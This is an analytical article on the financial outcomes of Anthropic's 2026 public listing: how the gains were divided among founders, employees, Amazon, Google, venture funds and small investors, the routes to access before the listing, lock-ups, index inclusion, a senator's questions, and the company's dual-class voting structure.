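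Investors' actual returns vary with when they invested most of their money. Sound Ventures, a firm that the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded, turned $435 million into about $7 billion, or 16 times its investment. Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion, which is only about four times its investment but a larger gain in dollars.

Investors also had to keep their shares to get the full gain. The bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic in 2024. Smalera puts the proceeds at $884 million, but that figure covers only the first of two main sales, which together raised about $1.3 billion. If the estate had kept its shares and they had grown in value as much as Amazon's cheaper notes, they would have been worth about $50 billion at the offering.

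### How much of the gain came before the listing

For the company as a whole, the gain divides into two parts:

- gain before the listing = pre-money value at the offering − capital that private investors had paid in
- gain after the listing = current market value − post-money value at the offering

Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares, including the banks' extra shares. It created 1.4 billion of the total for the offering and the private sale, so just under 12 billion existed before. At $83 each, those earlier shares were worth $995 billion. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, investors had paid in about $141 billion, so the gain before the listing was about $854 billion.

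All 13.4 billion shares together were worth $1,112 billion at the offer price and $1,533 billion at $114.44. The gain after the listing was therefore $421 billion, and the part that arose before it was

854 ÷ (854 + 421) = 67%.

The larger share count behind the $1.5 trillion valuation gives 69%. The result therefore depends heavily on the share price and only slightly on which share count is used.

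| Share price | Change from offer price | Part of all gains that arose before the listing |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, late November) | −11% | Over 100%, because value had fallen since the offering |
| $88.91 (close, 20 November) | +7% | 92% |
| $97.17 (close, 19 November) | +17% | 82% |
| $106.45 (close, 30 November) | +28% | 73% |
| $114.44 (morning, 4 December) | +38% | 67% |
| $124.17 (high, 4 December) | +50% | 61% |
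| $147 (hypothetical) | +77% | 50% |
| $200 (hypothetical) | +141% | 35% |

If a company is worth more than its investors have paid in when it lists, the share of its total gain made before listing starts at 100% and falls only if the stock then rises. A figure from the third week of trading therefore mostly reflects how recent the listing is. If Anthropic's shares reach $200 in 2030, most of the gain will have come while the public could buy.

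The calculation also assumes that the public could buy at the offer price of $83. Many small investors couldn't and had to buy once trading began. By the first day's close, 82% of the gain up to 4 December had already happened.

Most of the gain since the listing has also gone to people who invested in or worked at Anthropic before it. They held about 12 billion of the 13.4 billion shares, so they received roughly $376 billion of the $421 billion gain. The shares sold in the public offering gained about $35 billion, and those sold privately to chip and cloud companies gained about $10 billion. Even if the price rose for a long time, new shareholders would get a small part of the total gain unless earlier holders sold to them first.

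Nearly all of this wealth is still on paper. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering, for about $2 billion. The seven co-founders sold all of these, about 3.38 million each, so the other early holders took no cash from the offering. If everyone tried to sell at once, they would get far less than $114 a share. In October the research firm New Constructs said Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin reports, though the market has so far valued it higher. Private investors had paid in almost exactly $144 billion, so on that estimate they had gained next to nothing as a group.

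### Who held the shares

The table shows who owned Anthropic after the offering and the private sale, before the banks bought their extra shares. The founders' figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

| Holder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| Seven co-founders | 1.67 billion | 12.6% | $139 billion |
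| Buyers in the public offering | 0.98 billion | 7.4% | $81 billion |
| Six other companies in the private sale | 0.19 billion | 1.5% | $16 billion |
| Everyone else | 6.7 billion | About 50% | About $560 billion |

Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than its founders do together, although their shares carry no votes. Google has paid in about $33 billion, including $10 billion in the private sale. At the offering, its stake was worth 4.5 times that total. Amazon has paid in about $18 billion. Lichtenberg estimates that the two companies had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion, but this leaves out Amazon's unconverted notes, which would give it shares worth another $128 billion. Including them raises the combined gain to about $385 billion and the value of Amazon's stake to 16 times what it paid.

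The cloud companies' gains reach more people than the venture investors' gains, because Amazon and Google are listed and most pension savers own some of their shares. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon booked gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, mainly Anthropic, between January and September 2026. But each saver gains little, because a gain of $100 billion adds only about 4% to the value of a company worth $2.5 trillion.

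As a group, employees did better than the founders. They held about 1.8 billion stock options, with an average purchase price of $2.91 a share, and 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). At $83 a share, the average option was worth $80.09, and the options and awards together were worth about $235 billion. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees.

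The average of $44 million per employee ($232 billion divided by 5,300) is misleading because early staff received far more shares than recent ones, some of the awards belong to people who have left, and some will be lost if their holders leave too soon. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…* (Fore, 2026) gives an estimate of at least 400 early employees with more than $100 million, while Cameron cites an estimate of 600. Both estimates come from models of who received what, since Anthropic doesn't publish individual holdings below its top executives.

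Venture capital firms hold smaller stakes in Anthropic than in most companies that go public. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, but none owns more than 5%, and Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures, two of its best-known early backers, each own less than 2%. A typical startup sells large stakes to a few firms while its valuation is low. But Anthropic raised most of its money after its valuation had passed $180 billion, so each billion dollars bought a small percentage.

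Sovereign wealth funds, mutual funds and pension funds also own part of the remaining half of the company. They include GIC of Singapore, Qatar's investment authority, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price. Most of them invested in 2025 or later, and the offer price is about 6.5 times what they paid, or less. The public institutions that represent ordinary savers therefore shared in the gains but mostly missed the years with the highest returns.

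After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors 47%. Microsoft's stake was then worth about $135 billion, about ten times the $13 billion it had committed. At SpaceX, Elon Musk probably gained the most, because he was the largest shareholder of both SpaceX and xAI. Their merger gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company. That stake was worth $250 billion in February and, allowing for dilution in the offering, about $335 billion at the listing.

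### Gains for people who never invested

Charities own some of the shares and have been promised others. The OpenAI Foundation has the largest such holding. Its 26% stake was worth $130 billion in October 2025. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The $122 billion round of March 2026 would have diluted the stake to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion at the new valuation. The foundation's first announced programme was $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks.

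The foundation's 26% stake is still a poor measure of how much the public gained, because OpenAI began as a nonprofit that owned everything. Donors and the nonprofit's early staff created part of the value that private investors now hold. Whether 26% was a fair share for the nonprofit to keep depends on what OpenAI would have become without private investment. It probably could not have paid for its computing.

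Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. The shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price and $97 billion on 4 December. They carry no votes, and the fund's wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's success. A charity that uses AI shares to fund research on AI risks has the least money when the industry does badly, possibly because of an accident.

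The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would be about 1.3 billion shares, worth $111 billion at the offer price and $153 billion on 4 December. If they keep the pledges, charities would receive more from the founders than from the Public Benefit Fund. But the pledges are not legally binding, according to the filing cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez. The founders also choose which causes to support and when, and a fall in the share price would reduce the value of the gifts.

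Sovereign wealth funds bring some gains to citizens through government budgets. Singapore's government, for example, is allowed to spend up to half of the long-term returns it expects on its reserves, which GIC and Temasek help to invest. Even a Singaporean with no savings therefore has a tiny indirect interest in Anthropic. The United States has no comparable national fund with a stake in these companies.

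In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would collect 2.5% of the value of large companies each year, payable in shares, along with a tax on land. The fund would distribute the proceeds to every adult citizen. At Anthropic's offering value of $1.1 trillion, one year's payment would be $28 billion, or about $100 per adult. If the fund kept the shares, it would own 22% of the company after ten years. Altman's plan covered private companies as well as listed ones, so the public would not have had to wait for a listing. Valuing private companies would have been a problem, though, because a tax on reported value gives companies a reason to underreport it.

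*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that companies voluntarily promise in advance to donate a rising fraction of any profits that are extremely large relative to the world economy. In its example, payments begin when annual profits exceed 0.1% of world output, which is now more than $100 billion. Anthropic would have owed nothing so far, even though its shareholders have gained more than $1 trillion, because share prices rise years before the profits investors expect. Such a promise is easier for a young company to accept because it costs nothing at first, but it produces no donations if the expected profits never come.

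### Companies that listed early

Amazon listed in May 1997 at $18 a share, which valued it at about $440 million. Adjusted for later share splits, the offer price was 7.5 cents, and the shares ended 2025 at about $231. A public investor who put in $1,000 at the offer price and never sold had roughly $3 million by then. Google listed in August 2004 at $85, or about $2.13 adjusted for splits, and ended 2025 at about $313. A $1,000 investment at the offer price had grown to around $147,000.

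Anthropic was already so valuable when it listed that its public shareholders cannot make the kind of gain that turned a few thousand dollars of Amazon shares into a life-changing sum. A rise as large as Google's would take the company from $1.1 trillion to more than $160 trillion, well above the world's annual output. Buyers at the offering could still do very well, since a tenfold rise is conceivable if AI takes over a large part of the world's work.

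The percentage of gains that came before the listing is a bad way to compare the companies. Two weeks after Google listed, when its shares traded at about $100, it was 84%, higher than Anthropic's 67% on 4 December. Google's percentage is now below 1% because the public's gain grew much larger over the next 20 years, not because its early investors became less successful. The valuation at the listing is a better comparison because it limits how far the shares can still rise.

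Amazon and Google are also the two best-known successes of their generation. Most people who bought internet shares in the late 1990s owned companies other than Amazon, and many of those companies failed. Amazon's own shares fell by more than 90% between late 1999 and autumn 2001. Early access exposed the public to those losses too, and anyone who sold in 2001 missed nearly all of the later gain.

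Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that train large AI models, offer a closer comparison. They listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026. Zhipu sold shares at HK$116.20 and MiniMax at HK$165, which valued each company at about US$6.5 billion. Zhipu was about six and a half years old and MiniMax about four, so neither was far from Anthropic's age when it listed. The main difference was that Anthropic was worth about 170 times as much as either company when the public could first buy its shares.

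On their first day of trading, Zhipu's shares rose 13%, to HK$131.50, and MiniMax's rose 109%, to HK$345. Early listing can still leave small investors with less than they expect. Someone who couldn't get MiniMax shares in the offering had to pay more than twice the offer price by that evening.

The Hong Kong listings show that a company can develop large AI models with public shareholders. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI could have listed at the same stage without falling behind competitors. Chinese developers had much less private money available, and each of these offerings raised only about $600 million, less than a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. Since 2023 Hong Kong has also had special listing rules for technology companies with little or no revenue. A US company can also list without revenue, but public investors in early 2023 might have offered Anthropic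 a low price for its shares or refused to fund its losses for long.

### Whether early investors were paid for risk

Defenders of private markets reply that early investors took a risk that the public did not have to take. In March 2025 nobody knew that Anthropic's revenue would grow more than tenfold within 18 months, and looking only at companies that succeeded makes past investments seem less risky than they were.

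The multiples show how much risk would justify the return. Suppose an investment either rises to 17.9 times its value in 20 months, as Anthropic's Series E did, or becomes worthless. An investor who wants 25% a year to compensate her for the risk needs an average of 1.45 times her money over that period, which requires a chance of success of 1.45 ÷ 17.9, or about 8%. If she thought the chance was higher, she would expect to earn more than 25% a year.

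By March 2025 Anthropic had substantial sales and the backing of Amazon and Google, so a total loss was unlikely. That suggests the price that month was low even for the risk. But the all-or-nothing example is too simple, since Anthropic might also have grown modestly and sold for about what investors had paid. We also can't tell from one extremely good outcome how likely a sensible person would have thought it beforehand.

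Some competitors disappointed their investors. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, and Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff less than a year later. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which had raised more than $400 million, in 2024. Investors in both startups reportedly got about their money back through licensing payments from Microsoft and Amazon. Builder.ai, a British startup that sold AI-assisted app development, went into insolvency in 2025 after raising more than $450 million. Its failure illustrates the general risk of investing in AI startups more than the risk Anthropic's investors took, because it did not train frontier models.

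Most venture investments lose money. The investment firm Correlation Ventures found that about 65% of more than 21,000 venture financings from 2004 to 2013 returned less than investors had put in. Only 4% returned ten times the money or more. Suppose an investor puts equal sums into ten companies and loses everything on nine. If she gets back 17.9 times her money on the tenth, she ends with 1.79 times her original total. If she gets back five times her money on the tenth, she loses half of that total.

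Venture funds spread their money across many companies, and their average returns have been lower than Anthropic's. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2014), in *Private Equity Performance*, found that the average US venture fund beat the stock market in the 1990s but trailed it in the 2000s. Small investors as a group may therefore have lost little by missing out on venture capital. Had they been able to invest, they might have done worse than the funds, because the most promising companies can choose their investors and the weaker ones take whoever is left. The loss from exclusion is large only for those who would have owned the few winners, for example through a fund that held all the frontier AI companies.

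The defence is much weaker for late rounds. When Anthropic sold $65 billion of Series H shares at the end of May 2026, it was days from submitting its draft prospectus and had $47 billion of annualised revenue. By the method above, the Series H shares were worth about $93 billion at the offering less than six months later, and $128 billion on 4 December. These investors also had the protection of preferred shares. They had to wait to sell and could not be sure the listing would succeed, but they were not funding an untested startup. Small investors could have borne the same risk as easily as they bore the risk of buying in November.

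Late private investors don't always do so well. Someone who owned SpaceX shares at the February merger valuation of $1.25 trillion had gained about 34% by the June listing, after dilution. At the August price that gain had shrunk to about 7%, while investors who bought in the public offering, only four months after the merger, had lost about 20%.

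## How small investors got access before and at the listings

Millions of small investors owned a little of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX before any of them listed, mostly without choosing to, because their pension funds held shares in Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Anyone who wanted a larger stake had to pay higher fees or accept a weaker legal claim.

| Route before the listing | Minimum purchase | Cost | Part of the money in frontier AI companies | What the buyer owned |
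|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed company with a stake | One share or less; usually 100 shares for SoftBank in Tokyo | Often no commission | About 3% to 12%; perhaps a third at SoftBank | Shares in the listed company |
| Ordinary mutual fund | None at Fidelity | Usually under 1% a year | Usually a few percent at most | Fund shares that the fund buys back daily |
| Interval or similar fund | $10 at Fundrise, $500 at ARK | 1.85% and 2.75% a year | A larger part, spread over several companies | Fund shares that the fund buys back at set times |
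| Listed closed-end fund | One share | 2.5% a year at Destiny Tech100, plus any premium | A larger part, spread over several companies | Fund shares that only another investor will buy |
| Special purpose vehicle | Often tens of thousands of dollars | An upfront fee and part of the gains | Nearly all | Part of the vehicle |
| Token | A few dollars | Varies by platform | All, if the issuer really has the shares | A claim on the issuer |

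### Listed companies with a stake

At the offer price, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth $289 billion, including unconverted notes. Amazon was worth about $2.5 trillion at its share price at the end of 2025. On those figures, someone with $1,000 of Amazon shares indirectly held roughly $120 of Anthropic. Anthropic made up about 4% of Alphabet's value, and OpenAI made up about 3% of Microsoft's after the October 2025 reorganisation.

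If Anthropic's value doubles and nothing else changes, Amazon's shareholders gain about 12% and Alphabet's about 4%. Alphabet has also owned part of SpaceX since 2015. SmartAsset's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) names Salesforce as another indirect route, with an Anthropic stake worth about $5 billion in June 2026.

Of the large listed investors, SoftBank offered the most concentrated exposure. It owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's valuation then, the stake was worth about $55 billion, perhaps a third of SoftBank's market value. But anyone who bought SoftBank shares was also exposed to its heavy debts and its large holding in the chip designer Arm.

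Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, but their shares can move for many other reasons. On the morning Anthropic listed, futures prices implied a 25% gain in Anthropic's shares, and before the market opened Amazon had risen 2.4% and Alphabet 4.1%, according to Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*. A 25% gain on their stakes would explain a rise of about 3% at Amazon but only 1% at Alphabet.

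### Funds that held private shares

Even a small Anthropic stake could matter to a mutual fund's investors because the company's value rose so much. If a fund had put 1% of its money into the March 2025 round and its other investments had stayed flat, Anthropic's 17.9-fold rise would have lifted the whole fund by about 17% by the listing. The stake would then have made up 15% of the fund, the limit for illiquid assets, so a mutual fund could not have started with much more and stayed within the rules.

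Interval funds can hold far more private stock because they buy back only a limited amount at a time. ARK's Venture Fund, which has owned shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, offers to buy back about 5% of its shares each quarter. If investors holding 20% of such a fund all try to sell all their shares at once, each can sell only a fourth of them and must wait at least three months to sell more.

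A closed-end fund listed on an exchange usually doesn't buy its shares back at all. An investor who wants to leave sells to someone else, at whatever price that person will pay. When a fund is one of the few ways to own a famous private company, that price can rise far above the value of the fund's holdings. The gap is called a premium, and a buyer's return depends on what happens to it:

return = (1 + growth of holdings) × (1 + final premium) ÷ (1 + initial premium) − 1

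Suppose a fund owns $10 of private AI shares for each of its own shares, and an investor pays $25 for one of them, a premium of 150%. Over the next year the holdings rise 60%, to $16 per share.

| Premium a year later | Price of the fund | Investor's return |
|---|---|---|
| 150% | $40.00 | +60% |
| 50% | $24.00 | −4% |
| None | $16.00 | −36% |
| 10% discount | $14.40 | −42% |

If the premium disappears, $1,000 becomes $640 instead of $1,600, so the investor loses more than a third of her money even though she was right about the AI companies. A listing is a likely time for the premium to disappear, because anyone can then buy the AI company's shares directly.

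Destiny Tech100, a closed-end fund with stakes in SpaceX and OpenAI, traded at a much larger premium than this. It listed in March 2024 with holdings worth about $5 a share, and two weeks later its price briefly passed $100. The holdings would have had to rise about twentyfold to match that price. By that summer the shares traded below $15.

### Special purpose vehicles and tokens

A special purpose vehicle that holds one company's shares gives nearly pure exposure to that company, but the fees can be high, especially when one vehicle invests through another. For example, an investor might put in $100,000 at the price of Anthropic's Series H, which had doubled by 4 December. Without a vehicle, she would have $200,000. If each vehicle took 10% of the money upfront and 20% of any gain, she would have $164,000 with one vehicle and $138,000 with two. In the second case, the two managers would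 have taken about three-fifths of her gain.

She may also own nothing. *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026) cites a warning from Anthropic that it does not let such vehicles acquire its stock and that people should assume any public pre-IPO offer is invalid. According to SmartAsset, Anthropic said that unauthorised transfers may be void, including those made through forward contracts (promises to deliver shares later) or tokens. If a transfer is void, the vehicle has no shares to pass on at the listing, and its investors can only try to recover their money from whoever sold to them.

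OpenAI published a similar warning in August 2025. The companies had their own reasons to discourage these sales, since they wanted to choose their shareholders and avoid having enough of them to trigger public reporting. But their contracts usually do restrict transfers, so buyers could not safely dismiss the warnings. Some vehicles were genuine, such as the one Menlo Ventures used for its 2024 investment in Anthropic. Small investors had little chance of telling such a vehicle from a bad one, because they could not inspect the company's share register.

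Tokens put another layer between the buyer and the shares. In summer 2025 the broker Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI replied that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had not approved any transfer. Robinhood said the OpenAI tokens got their value from its stake in a special purpose vehicle. A customer therefore had a claim on Robinhood, which had a claim on the vehicle, which had a claim on OpenAI.

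At the listings, crypto platforms tried to sell tokens at the offer price, with poor results. Binance Wallet offered Anthropic tokens at 5% above that price, and within hours customers had committed $500 million, the most Binance would accept. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto platform’s plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO*, reports that minutes after trading began, the platform announced it had not obtained enough shares. It promised to refund everyone and give away the tokens it could supply. In June it had cancelled a similar SpaceX offer and returned the money.

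Those customers got their money back but missed most of the gain they had tried to buy. With the 5% fee, each token would have cost $87.15, and Anthropic closed its first day at $97.17. Another platform, Ondo, promised only to offer tokens at market prices after trading started. That promise is easier to keep, but the tokens have little advantage over the shares for an American with a brokerage account.

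### OpenAI's sale through banks

About $3 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised privately in March 2026 came from individuals who bought through banks. They invested at the same valuation as the large investors and got much more direct exposure to OpenAI than Microsoft shareholders had. Banks typically reserve such deals for wealthy clients, set high minimum investments and charge for access, which they often provide through their own pooled vehicles.

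The sale widened access among people who could already buy private securities and supplied only 2.5% of the round. OpenAI reportedly planned to bring more family offices and rich individuals into its next round (杨, 2026, *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络*).

### Who got shares at the offer price

Small investors usually get 5% to 10% of a US offering, according to Fidelity figures in ABC News' *SpaceX wants regular investors to help its stock launch* (2026). SpaceX and Anthropic both gave them a larger share, but less than the highest figures mentioned beforehand.

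| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Considered for small investors | Up to 30% | 15% to 20% |
| Reported final share | About 20% | About 15% |
| Value at the offer price | $15 billion | $12 billion |
| Part of the whole company | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The SpaceX percentages and Anthropic's planned range come from Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026). According to Bercea, Anthropic's final prospectus says only that small investors received less than 20%. The 15% figure is less certain because it comes from a one-line report by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026).

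Small investors' 15% allocation came to about 147 million Anthropic shares. The seven chip and cloud companies in the private sale got more than twice as many at the same price. Google and Nvidia each took about $10 billion of stock. By the morning of 4 December, the small investors' shares had gained about $4.6 billion, or 0.4% of the total gains of Anthropic's investors and staff since its founding.

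Investors did not have to be accredited to apply for shares. In the United States, customers of Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*Trade could request shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic, although each broker could set its own conditions. For SpaceX, Fidelity accepted customers with as little as $2,000 in their accounts, compared with the $100,000 or $500,000 it requires for other offerings. Anthropic also posted its roadshow video and a guide to taking part on a public website.

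Individuals outside the United States could also apply for shares in Anthropic's offering. Banks and apps such as Revolut and Trade Republic took applications in the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and nine countries of the European Economic Area. Anthropic did not run a directed share programme, which would have reserved stock for people it chose, such as customers or employees' relatives.

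According to *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, Robinhood's chief brokerage officer said that every customer who wanted Anthropic shares received at least one. A single share cost $83 and had gained only $14.17 by the end of the first day. By contrast, more than half of the roughly 1,200 institutions that placed orders got nothing, and European institutions did especially badly.

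Companies have a financial reason to include small investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Business Insider that individuals' money is "less sensitive to price", which lets banks charge more for the shares than institutions alone would pay. Anthropic did price its shares above the planned range, at $83, but the first trade was 34% higher, so small investors who got shares at $83 did not overpay relative to the market that day.

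Most small investors seem to have kept their shares at first. Vanda Research, which tracks individuals' trading, expected their purchases and sales on the first day to total $700 million to $800 million, a record for an IPO, with purchases exceeding sales by only $50 million to $60 million. That implies sales of about $350 million, under 3% of the shares they had received. Even if Vanda's data miss many trades, there was no rush to sell. One reason may be that brokers often bar customers from future offerings if they sell within a couple of weeks.

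### Lock-ups and early staff sales

A lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for a period after a listing. Without one, thousands of employees and early investors could sell at once, and the price might collapse before new shareholders had time to judge the company. The lock-up is a contract with the banks, not a legal requirement, so the company and the banks can agree to exceptions.

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Most existing holders can sell after 180 days at the latest, while the co-founders and some larger holders have to wait up to 365 days to sell their last shares. Bercea gives the maximum released at each stage.

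| Date | Most shares that holders may newly sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million, held by staff, former staff and directors other than the founders |
| 15 December and 5 January | 303 million each time |
| 19 January and 2 February | 353 million each time |
| After the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion, then further stages |
| By 17 May 2027 | Up to 3.0 billion more |
| By 18 November 2027 | The rest, including most of the co-founders' shares |

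By early February, existing holders may sell up to 1.6 billion shares, compared with the 1.1 billion the public bought in the offering. Small investors who bought in November therefore did so while most of the company's shares were still locked up. The prospectus disclosed the lock-up releases, so the price should already reflect some of the expected selling. Field and Hanka (2001), in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups*, studied 1,948 lock-ups and found that shares fell by about 1.5% relative to the market around the expiry date. The drop was small, but few of those companies released close to $35 billion of stock in one day, as Anthropic could on 15 December.

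Anthropic's employees could sell about 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Staff often owe tax when share awards vest at a listing, and some had waited years to turn their shares into cash. This allowed staff to sell up to 315 million extra shares that morning, nearly a third as many as the company and its founders had just sold. These sales may help explain why the price lost half of its opening gain by the close. The wider market also fell to a seven-month low that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*), so it is hard to say how much the staff sales mattered.

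Some early investors did not want to wait for the listing. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn* that a week before it, the broker JonesTrading was marketing up to $500 million of Anthropic stock at 3% to 5% above the offer price. Anthropic responded that it does not recognise transfers it has not approved.

### How index funds buy a new giant

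An index fund buys the companies in its index in proportion to their weights, regardless of whether the price is reasonable. Most savers will eventually own SpaceX and Anthropic through such funds, and how soon depends on which index their fund tracks.

The Nasdaq-100 covers the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. QQQ, a fund that follows the index, held about $460 billion in June. New companies used to wait for the index's annual revision in December, but Nasdaq changed its rules in 2026 so that some very large companies can enter after 15 trading days. SpaceX could therefore enter from about 7 July, and Anthropic from about 11 December.

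The company behind the S&P 500 refused to speed up entry for SpaceX. The index normally requires 12 months of trading and a net profit over the latest four quarters combined. Anthropic cannot meet the first condition before November 2027, and it lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, mostly through accounting changes in the value of its notes. Savers in a Nasdaq-100 fund could own Anthropic shares at least 11 months before savers in an S&P 500 fund. Some broader indexes had faster entry rules before 2026. MSCI could admit a very large new company after ten trading days, and CRSP, whose index Vanguard's total-market fund follows, could do so after five.

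How much an index fund has to buy depends on whether the index counts all of a company's shares or only those free to trade, known as the float. Suppose funds with $600 billion follow an index of companies worth $30 trillion in total. A new company worth $1.5 trillion joins, with a tenth of its shares free to trade.

| What the index counts | Weight of the new company | Funds must buy | Part of the float |
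|---|---|---|---|
| All shares | 4.8% | $28.6 billion | 19% |
| Shares free to trade | 0.5% | $3.0 billion | 2% |

Counting every share would make funds compete for a fifth of the available stock within days. Traders who knew the date could buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price.

Supporters of fast entry argue that it spreads ownership at little cost to savers. Savers in an index fund don't have to apply for shares, choose a broker or pay a premium, and the fund's yearly fee is a fraction of 1%. Slower entry can also make them miss gains. Tesla joined the S&P 500 in December 2020 at about 200 times its 2010 offer price, so people who invested only through that index missed the whole rise.

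Critics reply that fast entry makes savers buy at prices set by insiders. Tesla's example also supports their argument, because its shares rose 70% in the five weeks between the announcement that it would join the index and its entry, and index funds had to pay the higher price. Anthropic's staff could sell some shares from the first day of trading, but the next lock-up release, on 15 December, comes only days after the company can enter the Nasdaq-100. Index funds could therefore buy just before early holders are free to sell up to 303 million more shares. There is no evidence that anyone chose the dates for that reason.

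Outside investors trade the shares every day and can bet against them, so "prices set by insiders" overstates the problem. But insiders control the supply, and a small supply makes the price easier to push up. An index that counts only the float, meaning the shares available to trade, avoids most of this problem without making savers wait a year, because funds that track it buy little at first and add more as lock-ups end. Adding a company after 15 days is harder to defend if the index also counts shares that nobody can buy yet.

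In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving people a stake in the large AI companies without requiring them to buy shares. A US sovereign wealth fund would receive half of the companies' share capital, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

### Senator Warren's letter

The day after Anthropic published its prospectus, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, sent its chief executive, Dario Amodei, four pages of questions. She asked how the company could ensure that its technology would not become an existential threat, and how it would justify a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. She also asked about its ties to Amazon and Broadcom. She wrote that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets".

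Some of her questions covered what a small investor would need to know. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) reports that she asked about spending commitments the company cannot cancel and how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing link to it. If a supplier invests in a company and then buys its products, the company's sales can grow without much new demand from outside.

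Warren is reasonably concerned that a listing spreads risk to ordinary savers, though many already bore some of that risk through Amazon. The listing increased their exposure but also gave them audited accounts of what they owned.

Warren set a deadline of 3 November for a reply. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the letter, and no public reply is known. The offering went ahead on schedule. On the day trading began, Warren and other critics were still warning of risks to the financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026). Her party was in the minority when she wrote the letter and could not compel a company to answer. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027, and she is in line to chair the committee, which can issue subpoenas.

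## What charters and contracts say about who controls the companies

Small investors who bought Anthropic shares at the listing got one vote per share, but those votes will rarely decide anything. Anthropic's charter divides control between its seven co-founders and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has most of the votes, and at OpenAI a nonprofit foundation chooses the board.

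In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors and the board appoints the chief executive. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, selling the whole company or changing its charter normally requires approval from the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes. Someone who controls either the board or the shareholder vote can therefore block a sale or a change of purpose, but needs to control both to approve one.

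### Anthropic's five classes of shares

The classes described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separate votes from ownership almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders, staff and most investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
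| F | The co-founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of votes on general matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic investors, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

Class N shares generally convert to Class A shares when sold to a buyer unaffiliated with the holder, so such a buyer of Amazon's shares would generally get votes that Amazon can't use itself. Delaware law makes an exception for Class N holders, mainly by giving them a separate vote on charter changes that would harm their class in particular.

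All the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the general vote, however many Anthropic issues. An investor with 10% of Class A therefore has

10% × 49.9% = 4.99%

of the votes on general matters, and none in the election of the trust's directors. A stake that size would have cost about $72 billion at the offer price.

The co-founders also own around 19% of Anthropic's Class A shares, which adds almost 10 percentage points to their 50.1%. The 19% is based on about 8.7 billion Class A shares, which is the company's total minus the known Class N holdings.

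| Holder | General matters | Election of the trust's directors |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC | 50.1% | 0% |
| Co-founders' own Class A shares | About 9.6% | 0% |
| An investor with 10% of Class A | 4.99% | 0% |
| All other Class A holders | About 35% | 0% |
| Amazon and Google | 0% | 0% |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 0% | 100% |

If the founders agree, they win a general vote by about 60 to 40 even when every other shareholder opposes them. No founder can do this alone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three of the other six founders to direct the Class F share. He owned only about 2% of the company in August, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026).

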